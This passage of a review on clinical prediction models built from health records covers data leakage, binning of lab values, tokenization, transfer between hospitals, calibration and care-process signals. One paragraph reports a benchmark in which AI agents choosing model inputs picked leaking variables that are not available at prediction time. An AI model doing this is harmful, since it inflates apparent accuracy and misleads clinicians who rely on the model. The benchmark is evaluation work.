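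Learning the features does not prevent leakage, because training strengthens any token that predicts the outcome, including a leaked one. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a network that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The paper corrects an earlier version in which the inputs included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until discharge.

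A badly placed prediction time can cause leakage even when every timestamp is right. Suppose the invented patient gets worse. At 10:00 on Thursday the family and doctors agree to stop treating the illness and give only comfort care, and a doctor enters the order. The patient dies at 20:00 on Friday. A researcher who places each prediction 24 hours before death gives the network a record that already contains the order. The network learns that the order's token precedes death and gets an excellent AUROC, but by Thursday evening everyone on the ward expects the death. The record did not contain that token at noon on Wednesday, when a warning might have helped.

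*Do-not-resuscitate orders in patients with community-acquired pneumonia* reports that 62% of patients with such an order died within 30 days, compared with 4% of patients without one. When the order came late in the stay, the median time from order to death was four days, so a prediction made one day before death would usually come after the order.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes another timing mistake, in which researchers sometimes end the record at the event for patients who had one but use the whole stay for everyone else. Signs of an approaching discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without the event, and the model can use them to predict the outcome.

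Changing the outcome is one way to address the comfort-care problem. *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (2018) counted a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care note as a death, and left a gap of 12 or 24 hours between the last input and the first outcome that counted. Albu and colleagues suggest including contact with palliative care in the outcome. But the network then partly predicts decisions to limit treatment. In the pneumonia study, 38% of the patients with such an order were still alive after 30 days. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* found that the recording of these limits varied severalfold between American units, so the same patient could count as a death in one unit and a survivor in another.

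Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction time first and then checking when the computer system stored each input. This check is hard when the data hold only dates. In the Cosmos data, diagnoses have a date but no time, so Waxler and colleagues placed each one at midnight at the start of its day, or at the start of the visit if that was later. If a doctor diagnosed the invented patient with kidney injury at 15:00 on Wednesday, a prediction at noon that day would use the diagnosis before it was made.

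### Cutting numbers into bins

Suppose a developer divides the creatinine results in the training data into five equal-sized groups, from lowest to highest, with cutoffs at 0.7, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.4 mg/dL. The invented patient's result of 1.9 becomes the token "top fifth", and Tuesday's 1.1 becomes "fourth fifth".

Doctors commonly diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. This patient's rise of 0.8 meets that criterion. But the same two tokens could represent any rise from almost nothing (1.39 to 1.41) to several mg/dL. Thursday's token would still be "top fifth" if the result were 3.8, twice as high. No network, however large, could therefore determine from these tokens whether the criterion is met.

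The choice of bin limits affects which information is lost. The table compares five equal groups with ten equal groups and with the bins used in SOFA, a score for organ failure in intensive care. The top two limits for the ten groups are 1.4 and 1.8 here, and the SOFA limits are 1.2, 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0. Each table entry is a bin number, counted from the lowest bin.

| Cut | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
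| Fifths | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tenths | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| SOFA limits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Dividing creatinine values into deciles puts 1.5 and 1.9 mg/dL in different bins but, as in the first Curiosity models, groups 1.9 with 8.0, a sign of severe kidney failure. Using the SOFA cutoffs instead separates 8.0 from the other two values but groups 1.5 with 1.9.

How much the choice of bins matters depends on the task. In *LabTOP*, Im, Oh and Choi (2025) trained a network to predict the laboratory values of intensive-care patients. The average error, as a share of the range between each test's 1st and 99th percentiles, was 7.7% with five bins, 7.2% with ten, 6.7% with twenty, and 6.4% when the network read and wrote each number digit by digit.

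Test values help much less when predicting disease months ahead. In *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?*, Montgomery, Igel and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of encoding values from Danish hospital records. For breast cancer, lung cancer and stroke, adding the values gave only modest gains over listing which tests a patient had, and no encoding was consistently best. They point out that values may matter more over shorter periods, before doctors have turned a result into a diagnosis or a prescription. The invented patient's 1.9 has not yet led to either.

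Montgomery and colleagues also inserted artificial test results into the records and varied the number of bins from 3 to 100. The best number B grew with the number of results N roughly as

B = 1.14 × N^0.237

The formula gives about 10 bins for 10,000 results and 30 for a million. It is approximate, since the 95% confidence interval for its exponent runs from 0.086 to 0.387. It also may not suit every network. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) compared five bins with ten and found that neither was consistently better for some architectures.

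### Codes, times and the length of the history

Developers also have to limit the vocabulary. Waxler and colleagues kept the 1,000 most common numeric laboratory tests, which cover more than 99% of such results, and the 1,500 most common billed procedures, which cover 97.3% of those billed. A rare operation outside that list has no token, even if it is the most important event in a patient's medical history.

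Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled experiment on tokens, reported in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*. They pretrained eight versions of one transformer on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and tested each on 74 prediction tasks. One choice they varied was whether a test and its value shared a token ("creatinine, band 10") or took two ("creatinine", then "band 10"). The shared token was better on 73 of the 74 tasks, by 0.008 of AUROC on average, and needed 39.5% less computation. The advantage disappeared when they removed the values and kept only the codes. With separate tokens, the network has to learn from limited data that "band 10" means kidney trouble after creatinine and high blood sugar after glucose.

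Representing each event's time by the patient's age in days was 0.007 better than inserting tokens for the gaps between events, the method Curiosity uses. In a follow-up test, gap tokens were slightly worse than giving the model only the order of events. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2025), removing time made no significant difference on four tasks in the Boston data, and removing the measured values worsened predictions of death but not of readmission.

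Time mattered far more in LabTOP than in the Boston result. LabTOP's error was 13.4% when the model was given the time gaps between events and 6.4% when it was given the day and clock time. Im and colleagues attribute the difference to daily patterns such as fasting and routine morning blood tests. Dropping time because of the Boston result would have been a poor choice for predicting the next day's glucose.

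Including more kinds of events also shortens the patient history that fits in a model's input. With 2,048 tokens, LabTOP covered an average of 28.8 hours when the input held only laboratory tests and drugs, and 18.5 hours when it held six kinds of events. The extra events made predictions worse with 2,048 tokens but generally helped with 4,096. The first Curiosity models could take 8,192 tokens, and many patients' records were longer.

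### Moving a model to another hospital

Rajkomar and colleagues trained a separate network for each hospital, so a new hospital would need enough patients, computing power and expertise to train its own. They left the transfer of a trained network to future research. The established way to harmonise codes is the OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) standard, which they considered time-consuming and able to hold only part of the original data.

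OMOP defines a database with fixed tables and standard concepts for diagnoses, drugs and tests. As with LOINC, someone has to match the local codes to these concepts. The newer MEDS (Medical Event Data Standard) is much simpler. Each row holds a patient, a time, a code and sometimes a number. Developers can therefore run the same software on any hospital's data, as Jeanselme and colleagues did with six kinds of network at two hospitals. But MEDS doesn't require standard codes. Al Attrach and colleagues mention one from the Boston data, "INFUSION_END//225166", which marks the end of a potassium chloride infusion and would not appear in another hospital's records.

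People still have to map hospital records to a common standard, though teams can share that work. Guo and colleagues used records that the Toronto hospital had already gathered into a standard set of tables, and mapped the Boston records to OMOP with code from an existing community project. Both datasets were then in the MEDS format with OMOP concepts. Even so, 69.8% of the Boston events had no token in the Toronto vocabulary. The Toronto network reached an average AUROC of 0.815 on Boston patients, compared with 0.842 for a network trained in Boston.

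That gap is more than three times as large as the effect of any token design in the same study. Differences in codes don't explain all of it, since one hospital treats children and the other's data cover adults. Bins can also transfer poorly between hospitals. Children normally have lower creatinine than adults, so limits computed in Toronto could put a healthy adult's 1.0 in a high band. Recording habits differ too. Jeanselme and colleagues also found that a network from Stanford did worse at Columbia than a local one, and they counted an average of 118.4 distinct events per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford.

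Some developers replace codes with their written descriptions, so that a language model can relate "creatinine" at one hospital to "creatinine" at another. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, present this as a way to make a model independent of the codes it was trained on. Someone still has to supply the descriptions. Al Attrach and colleagues found that an existing software package lacked descriptions for 75% of its codes, and filled them in. This left the AUROC for predicting death after discharge at 0.71, and keeping the language model's weights fixed during training raised it to 0.81.

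### How much work is left

With learned features, nobody has to pick 28 variables for each outcome, choose windows for summarising them, or decide how to fill an empty cell in an hourly table. Waxler and colleagues designed one set of tokens and used it for 78 tasks. Most of the design work therefore happens once per model, and a mistake in it affects every later use. Researchers must still define the patients, outcomes and prediction times for each task. Waxler and colleagues had to define their diseases from codes, visit types and dates, and they acknowledge that these definitions don't always match what happened to the patient.

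No study seems to have compared how long the two approaches take on the same task. Guo and colleagues counted computing operations but not staff hours, and Albu and colleagues' figure of up to three months for preparing data is an estimate. Wornow and colleagues' 2023 review of 84 clinical foundation models found good evidence of better accuracy but little evidence that the models are simpler and cheaper to deploy. A hospital that wants fifty predictions could save a lot of work, but one that wants a single prediction probably saves little, because it still has to extract the data, define the outcome and check for leakage.

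AI agents may take over some of the remaining work, but so far they need careful instructions. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the inputs for models that predict death in hospital. In September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaking inputs, which are not yet available at the time of prediction, in all ten runs. When the instructions said that the prediction happens at admission, neither did so in any of ten runs. A Claude model did not leak with or without the instruction. Older models tested in August were less reliable. Despite the instruction, DeepSeek-chat leaked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four. A program that traced each input to its source caught these errors, but only because people had first written down when each item in the record becomes available.

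## Do learned features predict better than hand-built ones?

Sometimes they do, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model they are compared with. In the best-known result, Rajkomar and colleagues used networks to predict, 24 hours after admission, which patients would die in hospital. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.95 at Hospital A and 0.93 at Hospital B, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a logistic regression with 28 clinical variables. An alarm set to catch 80% of the deaths at Hospital A would flag 7.4 patients per death with the networks and 14.3 with the regression.

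### The 2018 result and its baselines

Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, objected that most people would wrongly take the 0.95 to mean that a patient whom the model expects to die has a 95% chance of dying. The 0.95 does not reflect how rare death is.

Pinker simulated risk scores by drawing them from two bell curves, one with a mean of 30 for patients who die and one with a mean of 20 for survivors, both with a standard deviation of 10. As the death rate fell from 50% to 2.5%, the AUROC stayed near 0.76 while the AUPRC fell from 0.75 to 0.12.

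Pinker also wrote that the paper had not reported what share of its alarms were correct. That was not quite fair, because 7.4 flagged patients per death is the same thing as 13.5% correct. Rajkomar, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Reply*, pointed this out, agreed that AUPRC was relevant, and published it for three kinds of model:

| Outcome | Hospital | Clinical regression | Simple model, full feature set | Deep learning |
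|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | A | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Death in hospital | B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Readmission within 30 days | A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Readmission within 30 days | B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | A | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Stay of at least 7 days | B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The middle column matters most for judging learned features. The clinical regressions used a short list of variables from published scores, so the networks had far more data as well as a different method. The simple model with the full feature set removes much of that data advantage. It accounts for about four fifths of the networks' gain over the clinical regression for long stays and about two thirds for readmission. For death, it accounts for about half the gain at Hospital A and a quarter at Hospital B, so the networks did add something there.

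It is uncertain how much the networks improved on the simple model. Only 170 of Hospital A's 9,624 test stays ended in death, and the 95% confidence intervals for the networks (0.34 to 0.48) and the simple model (0.25 to 0.39) overlap. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledged that the test sets were too small to compare the models firmly, though the networks scored higher in all six comparisons.

### When every model gets the same table

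Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*, examined 282 comparisons from 71 studies of clinical prediction. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, but it did better in the 137 with a high risk. Half of the studies had no more than 1,250 patients, and many of the methods were decision trees and similar models, so the review is better evidence that careless evaluation can favor machine learning than evidence about deep networks trained on millions of records.

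At that larger scale, John and colleagues predicted dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder with logistic regression, boosted trees (XGBoost) and two deep networks, one of them a transformer. They trained the models on up to six databases and tested them on eleven, from North America, Europe and Asia. On held-out patients from the training database, the four methods did not differ significantly. In other databases, regression and boosted trees ranked higher than both networks.

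That advantage came from the models trained on the four smaller databases, with 2.7 to 6.1 million people each. Among models trained on the two largest, with about 100 million people each, the methods performed the same. In the learning curves for dementia in the largest cohorts, all four methods also reached nearly the same AUROC, but regression and boosted trees needed fewer cases to do so. The lung cancer results are much weaker evidence, since the Columbia data had only 21 cases and the South Korean hospital's data only 41. A transformer trained on those 41 cases had an AUROC of 0.85 at that hospital but did poorly elsewhere.

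The study has one serious limit as a test of learned features. All four methods received the same flat table, which held the patient's age, sex and a score for other illnesses, plus a yes or no for each diagnosis and drug in the previous year. The table left out laboratory values and the order of events, so the transformer could not use its main strength, which is working with sequences. The study therefore compared ways of combining features that people had designed. John and colleagues suggested that sequence data and pretraining might change the result.

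*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), which draws on 30 reviews and studies, shows a similar pattern, with typical AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression, 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees and 0.84 to 0.88 for deep networks on tabular data. The paper warns that these ranges cannot isolate the effect of the model because the diseases, sample sizes and variables differ between studies.

### Pretrained networks against counts

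More recent studies compare pretrained networks with count-based models, which are standard models, such as boosted trees, that use counts of diagnoses, drugs and tests. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, used EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford patient records. They sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 broad groups, such as ischemic heart diseases, and counted how often each group appeared in the past year and before that, which gave each patient 776 features. They gave these features to boosted trees and to TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables.

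The study's second method gave CLMBR's learned patient representation to the same two models. The third used one language model to condense the record into a short summary and a smaller one to predict the outcome from that summary. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method for predictions made at a patient's earliest eligible visit.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Counts | CLMBR | Language models |
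|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least 7 days | 24.9% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 4.5% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Readmission | 8.2% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 4.6% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Hypertension | 14.3% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Heart attack | 7.1% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| High blood lipids | 12.7% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lupus | 2.6% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

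The counts beat CLMBR on seven of the eight outcomes. The language models had the highest average, 0.79 against 0.78 for the counts, but only because of lupus, which about 100 of the 3,864 patients developed. On AUPRC, the counts did better even for lupus, at 0.12 against 0.09. The language models that wrote the summaries had only 8 and 14 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available, so these results probably understate what the approach can do.

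Gao and colleagues also tried the counts without grouping the codes, and the results were worse on every task. Grouping is manual feature engineering, and skipping it makes the network look better by comparison. Adding laboratory values, which the counts left out, could probably have improved the results further.

Jeanselme and colleagues, whose benchmark was called FoMoH in an earlier version, got a result more favourable to networks. They pretrained six networks of about 120 million parameters each, once on Columbia's records and once on the Boston hospital's. They froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its representation for each task. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and boosted trees on each of two sets of hand-built features. The richer set had counts, lowest and highest values and other summaries over several time windows. They used the best of these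 four models for each task as the baseline.

On the 14 Columbia tasks, a network called MOTOR had the best average AUROC rank, 1.79, among six networks and the best baseline. CEHR-GPT, a network whose input included no laboratory results, came second at 3.43, followed by the baseline at 3.57 and the other four networks at 3.79 to 6.86. MOTOR also came first in Boston. It is pretrained to predict when each of about 8,000 codes will next occur. Jeanselme and colleagues suspect that this training on timing explains its lead, but the six networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

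Networks also performed more evenly across patients grouped by sex, race and how often they used health care. The hand-built baseline ranked last on this measure at both hospitals. The finding for race is uncertain because most patients at Columbia had no recorded race. The network from Stanford also did worse at Columbia than the hand-built baseline, so the advantage did not carry over from one hospital to the other.

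### Curiosity on 78 tasks

Waxler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their Curiosity models simulated each patient's future without any training on the task in question, while the competing models trained on up to 5 million labelled patients per task. The largest Curiosity model matched or beat the best competitor on most of the 78 tasks, but the results varied by type:

- It predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best competitor, and had smaller errors in predicting how many visits a patient would make in a year.
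- For flare-ups of a known chronic disease, such as asthma attacks, it had the higher AUROC on four of five tasks.
- For patients who had just changed diabetes treatment, it won most tasks. For those treated for high blood lipids, it lost every task of predicting a diagnosis, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.
- For first diagnoses of six diseases in the general population, it had the higher AUROC on one and the higher AUPRC on all six.

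In the last result, AUROC and AUPRC probably diverge because the model estimates a patient's risk as the share of simulations that contain the disease. If one patient has a true two-year risk of 0.5% and another 0.1%, the chance that none of a patient's 60 simulations contains the disease is 0.995^60, or 74%, for the first and 0.999^60, or 94%, for the second. Most such patients get an estimated risk of exactly zero, so the model cannot rank them against each other. This lowers the AUROC, which compares every case with every non-case. AUPRC depends much more on the patients with the highest estimated risks, for whom the disease appears in many simulations.

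A bigger concern is that the competing models may have been weak. The best was usually XGBoost, which was given counts of how often each of Curiosity's tokens appeared in the patient's history. Every test shares the same tokens for result bands. The invented patient's row of counts has "creatinine, 3" and one result each in bands 6, 7 and 10. If the record also had three potassium results, the row would not show which test was in band 10. The counts also cover the whole history, so a test from last week looks the same as one from ten years ago.

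Curiosity gets the tokens in order, so it can tell high creatinine from high potassium. Some of its lead may come from the baseline's inability to do this. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) easily avoids the problem by giving its count-based asthma models a separate feature for each combination of test and band, so they get the same laboratory information as the transformer.

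For each task in a sample, Waxler and colleagues also trained a transformer from scratch on the ordered tokens. XGBoost generally beat these transformers, even though its input was poorer. The order of events and a more flexible network were therefore not enough, which suggests that Curiosity's gains came from pretraining on a very large number of patients. But each transformer trained on only 1.28 million examples, and Waxler and colleagues left measuring the value of pretraining properly to later work.

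The 2026 successor reaches an AUROC of 0.799 for readmission in adults, compared with the 0.772 that Nagarathnam and colleagues report for the earlier model and 0.719 for the supervised competitor. Its AUROCs for death are also high, including 0.942 for death within 30 days of the start of a hospital stay. No competing model is reported for death, so these results show that the model ranks patients well but not whether a count-based model would do the same.

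### Why the networks win some comparisons and lose others

The amount of pretraining data is one likely reason. Waxler and colleagues trained models of many sizes at four fixed budgets of computation and found the size that worked best at each. If C is the amount of computation, the best number of parameters N and of training tokens D grew as

N ∝ C^0.520 and D ∝ C^0.512

With ten times the computation, both the model and its training data should be a little over three times as large. As pretraining loss fell, scores on clinical tasks improved along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then reaching a plateau. Most tasks had not reached the plateau.

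Still, the next increase in model size did little for some predictions. The successor has 4.3 times as many parameters, but its AUROCs for first diagnoses changed by between −1.7% and +1.9%. Errors in predicting laboratory values fell by 18% to 46%. Nagarathnam and colleagues had also changed the tokens, so that improvement cannot be attributed entirely to size, and the finer bands for test results are an obvious alternative explanation. The ideal amount of data was about 75 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,000 in the first study. They had improved the training method in the meantime, so such ratios are not fixed properties of health records.

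Jeanselme and colleagues varied the number of labelled patients from 100 to 100,000. With few labels, the best network generally beat the best baseline, and the gap often shrank as the labels increased. This makes sense because a regression on 768 learned features has far fewer weights to fit than one on thousands of counts, and the network already learned those features from millions of other patients during pretraining.

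For rare diseases, however, the networks had little or no advantage. These were ischemic stroke and a type of leukaemia, each affecting under 1% of patients. Training the whole network on 100,000 labelled patients did not reliably help with stroke either. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not capture events this rare. This is a problem for hospitals because they have few labelled cases of rare diseases. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a sample of 100 labelled patients will include about one case. Pretraining on 118 million patients may help, since Curiosity had a better AUPRC on first diagnoses, all of which affected under 1.5% of patients, but the baseline was weak, so it is hard to be sure.

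The kind of outcome also seems to matter. Curiosity's clearest advantages were in predicting readmissions and numbers of visits, which depend on a patient's pattern of contact with the health system. Diseases often depend on a few strong risk factors that counts already contain. In Gao and colleagues' boosted trees, the five most influential features for each of the four tasks they examined all came from the most recent year, so a long, ordered history may add little. When they predicted from each patient's latest visit instead of the earliest, which gave longer records, CLMBR did slightly better than the counts on long stays (0.811 against 0.808). The counts still did better on five of the other six outcomes.

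Learned features could help most with written notes, because free text is hard to turn into counts, but there is little evidence on this. Rajkomar and colleagues had notes from only one of their two hospitals, and they warned against attributing any difference between the hospitals to the notes, because the patients also differed. The other studies of pretrained networks described here used only coded data.

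### Repeated diagnoses that look like predictions

A high AUROC for "diabetes within the next year" may show only that the model can identify patients who already have diabetes. Chronic diseases are coded again at visit after visit, so a study that counts every code as an outcome mixes repeat diagnoses with new cases.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients already have a diabetes code, and 90 of them will get another next year. Of the remaining 900, 20 will get their first. A "model" with a single feature, whether the patient already has the code, scores as follows:

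- The study has 110 patients with the outcome, and 82% of them have the earlier code.
- It has 890 without the outcome, and 1% of them have the earlier code.
- Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90.
- Among the 900 patients without an earlier code, the same model gives everyone the same risk, and the AUROC is 0.50.

The 0.90 is calculated correctly, but it doesn't help a doctor predict who will develop diabetes. Waxler and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of first diagnoses by excluding anyone with an earlier code for the disease. They also required a diagnosis at two outpatient visits or one emergency or hospital visit, which removes some codes that doctors enter only to justify a test.

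Even this rule cannot guarantee that a diagnosis is new. Someone with long-standing diabetes who moves to a new health system may have no earlier code in the data, so the first visit there looks like the start of the disease. Waxler and colleagues mention this limit.

Their tests of flare-ups include, by design, patients who had already had one, since a doctor may well want to know who will have another asthma attack. But the AUROCs from these tests are not comparable with those for new disease. In the successor's results for adults, the AUROC is 0.834 for asthma attacks among people with asthma and 0.769 for a first diagnosis of asthma.

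The same problem affects predictions of everything that will happen during a visit. To measure it, Nagarathnam and colleagues filled in each visit with events from the patient's own past and scored the result as if it were a prediction. For office visits by infants between 28 days and 12 months old, copying past diagnoses gave an AUPRC of 0.31, while the Curiosity model reached 0.61. The model therefore did considerably more than repeat the record, but a reader could not tell how much from the 0.61 alone.

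### Can the risks be used as probabilities?

A hospital that wants to phone the 50 discharged patients most likely to return only needs a model that ranks patients well, but a rule such as "treat if the risk is above 10%" also needs calibrated risks. Better ranking did not guarantee better calibration. At Columbia, MOTOR ranked first for AUROC but was among the worst networks for calibration, with an average calibration rank of 4.71 against 3.00 for the best baseline. The differences in calibration were small with 100,000 labels, but with few labels, where the networks' ranking is most useful, the baseline was more consistently better calibrated.

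Networks trained on tables have a similar problem. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* describes a network that ranked participants in two American health surveys about as well as its competitors but made far less accurate yes-or-no decisions. In John and colleagues' study, calibration got worse for every method in new databases, but the four methods were equally well calibrated among models with an AUROC of at least 0.70.

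Leaving out unfinished simulations can bias risks estimated from simulated timelines. When predicting death, Nagarathnam and colleagues allowed up to four extra attempts to finish each timeline, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. If deaths are missing from the records, even a model that reproduces the records perfectly will underestimate the risk of death.

Rare outcomes can make calibration harder to check. If 50 of 5,000 patients have a disease, there are too few cases to measure a model's performance well, so Waxler and colleagues raised the number of cases to at least 500. A test group of 5,000 would then have 500 cases and 4,500 others, for a disease rate of 10% instead of the true 1%. They corrected for this by weighting each case by 50/500, or 0.1, and each other patient by 4,950/4,500, or 1.1. Without the weights, a perfectly calibrated model would appear to underestimate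 risk about tenfold, and its AUPRC would be far too high.

With those precautions, the simulated risks look reasonable for common events. When the first Curiosity models predicted the chance that a patient would make no office visits in a year, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was 6.5 percentage points for the smallest model and 4.3 for the largest. Nagarathnam and colleagues also plotted predicted against observed deaths for their new model. Both comparisons use averages over groups of patients from the same pool of health systems that supplied the training data. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that such results do not establish calibrated risks for individual patients, and that hospitals would have to check the model on their own patients before using it.

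## Do learned features capture illness or the habits of the hospital?

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients shows how well it predicts there, but not what its predictions depend on. Some patterns in a health record come from the patient's body, such as a rising creatinine level. Others are care-process signals, which reflect what staff did or how they recorded it, such as a doctor's decision to order a creatinine test at 4 am. A network that learns its own features will use both if they help predict the outcome. The main technical reason for wanting to interpret those features is that a care-process signal can predict very well on past records and then fail, or do harm, once the hospital acts on the predictions.

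### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example is a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

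The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This is medically backwards, but it was true of the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

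Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5% die with intensive care. The hospital's records reflect only the 5% rate, because nearly all the patients with asthma got intensive care. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of about 5% for a patient with asthma, lower than the 11% death rate among other pneumonia patients. That prediction is correct as long as doctors keep giving these patients intensive care. If the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, patients with asthma go home and their true risk rises to 20%. Testing the model on more of the old records would not reveal this problem, because they include almost no patients with asthma who stayed at home.

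The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule, and they could then delete it. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned it too, though a network has no single weight for asthma that anyone could look up.

The researchers could have fixed the networks' asthma problem by removing the variable, retraining without asthma patients, or relabelling those patients as deaths. But they dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The project used logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy.

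The worry about other patterns was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients, and it found the asthma effect again. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains this too. Predicted risk was also lower for patients without a blood urea nitrogen test, which measures kidney function, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. The heart-rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a value of 0 and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

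People chose all 46 variables in that dataset, so hand-built models pick up care-process signals too. Learned and hand-built features differ in how easily someone can notice these signals. An expert who notices and corrects the model's asthma effect still has to guess how dangerous untreated pneumonia is for patients with asthma, because withholding care to find out would be unethical.

### The time of a test and its result

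The asthma example covers one variable in one dataset. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured care-process signals across 272 kinds of laboratory test, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They predicted whether each patient would be alive three years later, starting with a basic model that used age, sex and race. For each kind of test, they then added either the result or the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind.

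Adding a test's timing, its result or both improved the prediction for 174 kinds of test, and timing was more predictive than the result for 118 of them (68%). Whether a test was ordered at all was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 kinds. An order was usually associated with a higher risk of death, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others common in routine check-ups, it was associated with a lower one.

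One example is the white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. A normal count is reassuring in itself, but doctors rarely order the test at 4 am unless the patient is ill.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude, using one kind of test at a time and no diagnoses or drugs, so the 68% does not estimate how much a modern network relies on timing. The hour of a test also partly reflects whether the patient was in hospital, and controlling for the clinical setting explained some but not all of the association. Some laboratory values also vary over the day.

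Researchers can mistake the effects of hospital routine for physiology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes a 24-hour rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

A sequence model gets all this timing information without anyone deciding to include it. The length of the record is also informative. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that patients in surgical risk class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, the healthiest.

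### Predicting from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a network could predict from clinicians' actions alone. They used charge records, which list what a hospital bills for, from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The record of one heart-attack patient's first day lists an electrocardiogram, aspirin and two tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. It doesn't include the troponin results, vital signs or notes.

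The network received the patient's demographics, some details of the admission, and the charges from the first calendar day. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared its AUROC with the best results of Rajkomar and colleagues' networks, which had the full record:

| Outcome | Charges only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

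They call the charge model's performance close to the benchmark, which is generous for predicting death. An AUROC of 0.89 means the model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly, compared with 5% at 0.95. But the charge model was at a disadvantage, because it had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 23:30, and it served 973 hospitals, while Rajkomar and colleagues tuned their networks to two. It also did better than their regression on vital signs and laboratory results, which scored 0.85 and 0.86, although the patients were different.

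The experiment shows that a model can achieve most of the performance using only clinicians' actions, but not that networks with the full record rely on them. A failing kidney causes both the abnormal result and the repeated orders, so a model can get much the same information from either, and its AUROC can't be used to tell which one it used.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also found that a network trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the network trained on all patients. They suggest that the same order means different things in different illnesses, so these models work best after a doctor has made the diagnosis.

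Some EHR foundation models, including the original CLMBR and the network that came second in Jeanselme and colleagues' comparison at Columbia, have inputs much like a hospital bill, with no test results. Giving a model only the results doesn't fully hide which tests doctors ordered either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a transformer that works on 39 laboratory values, after a separate network fills in the missing ones, but information about which tests had been ordered remained partly accessible to the prediction model.

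### What happens when clinicians act on the score

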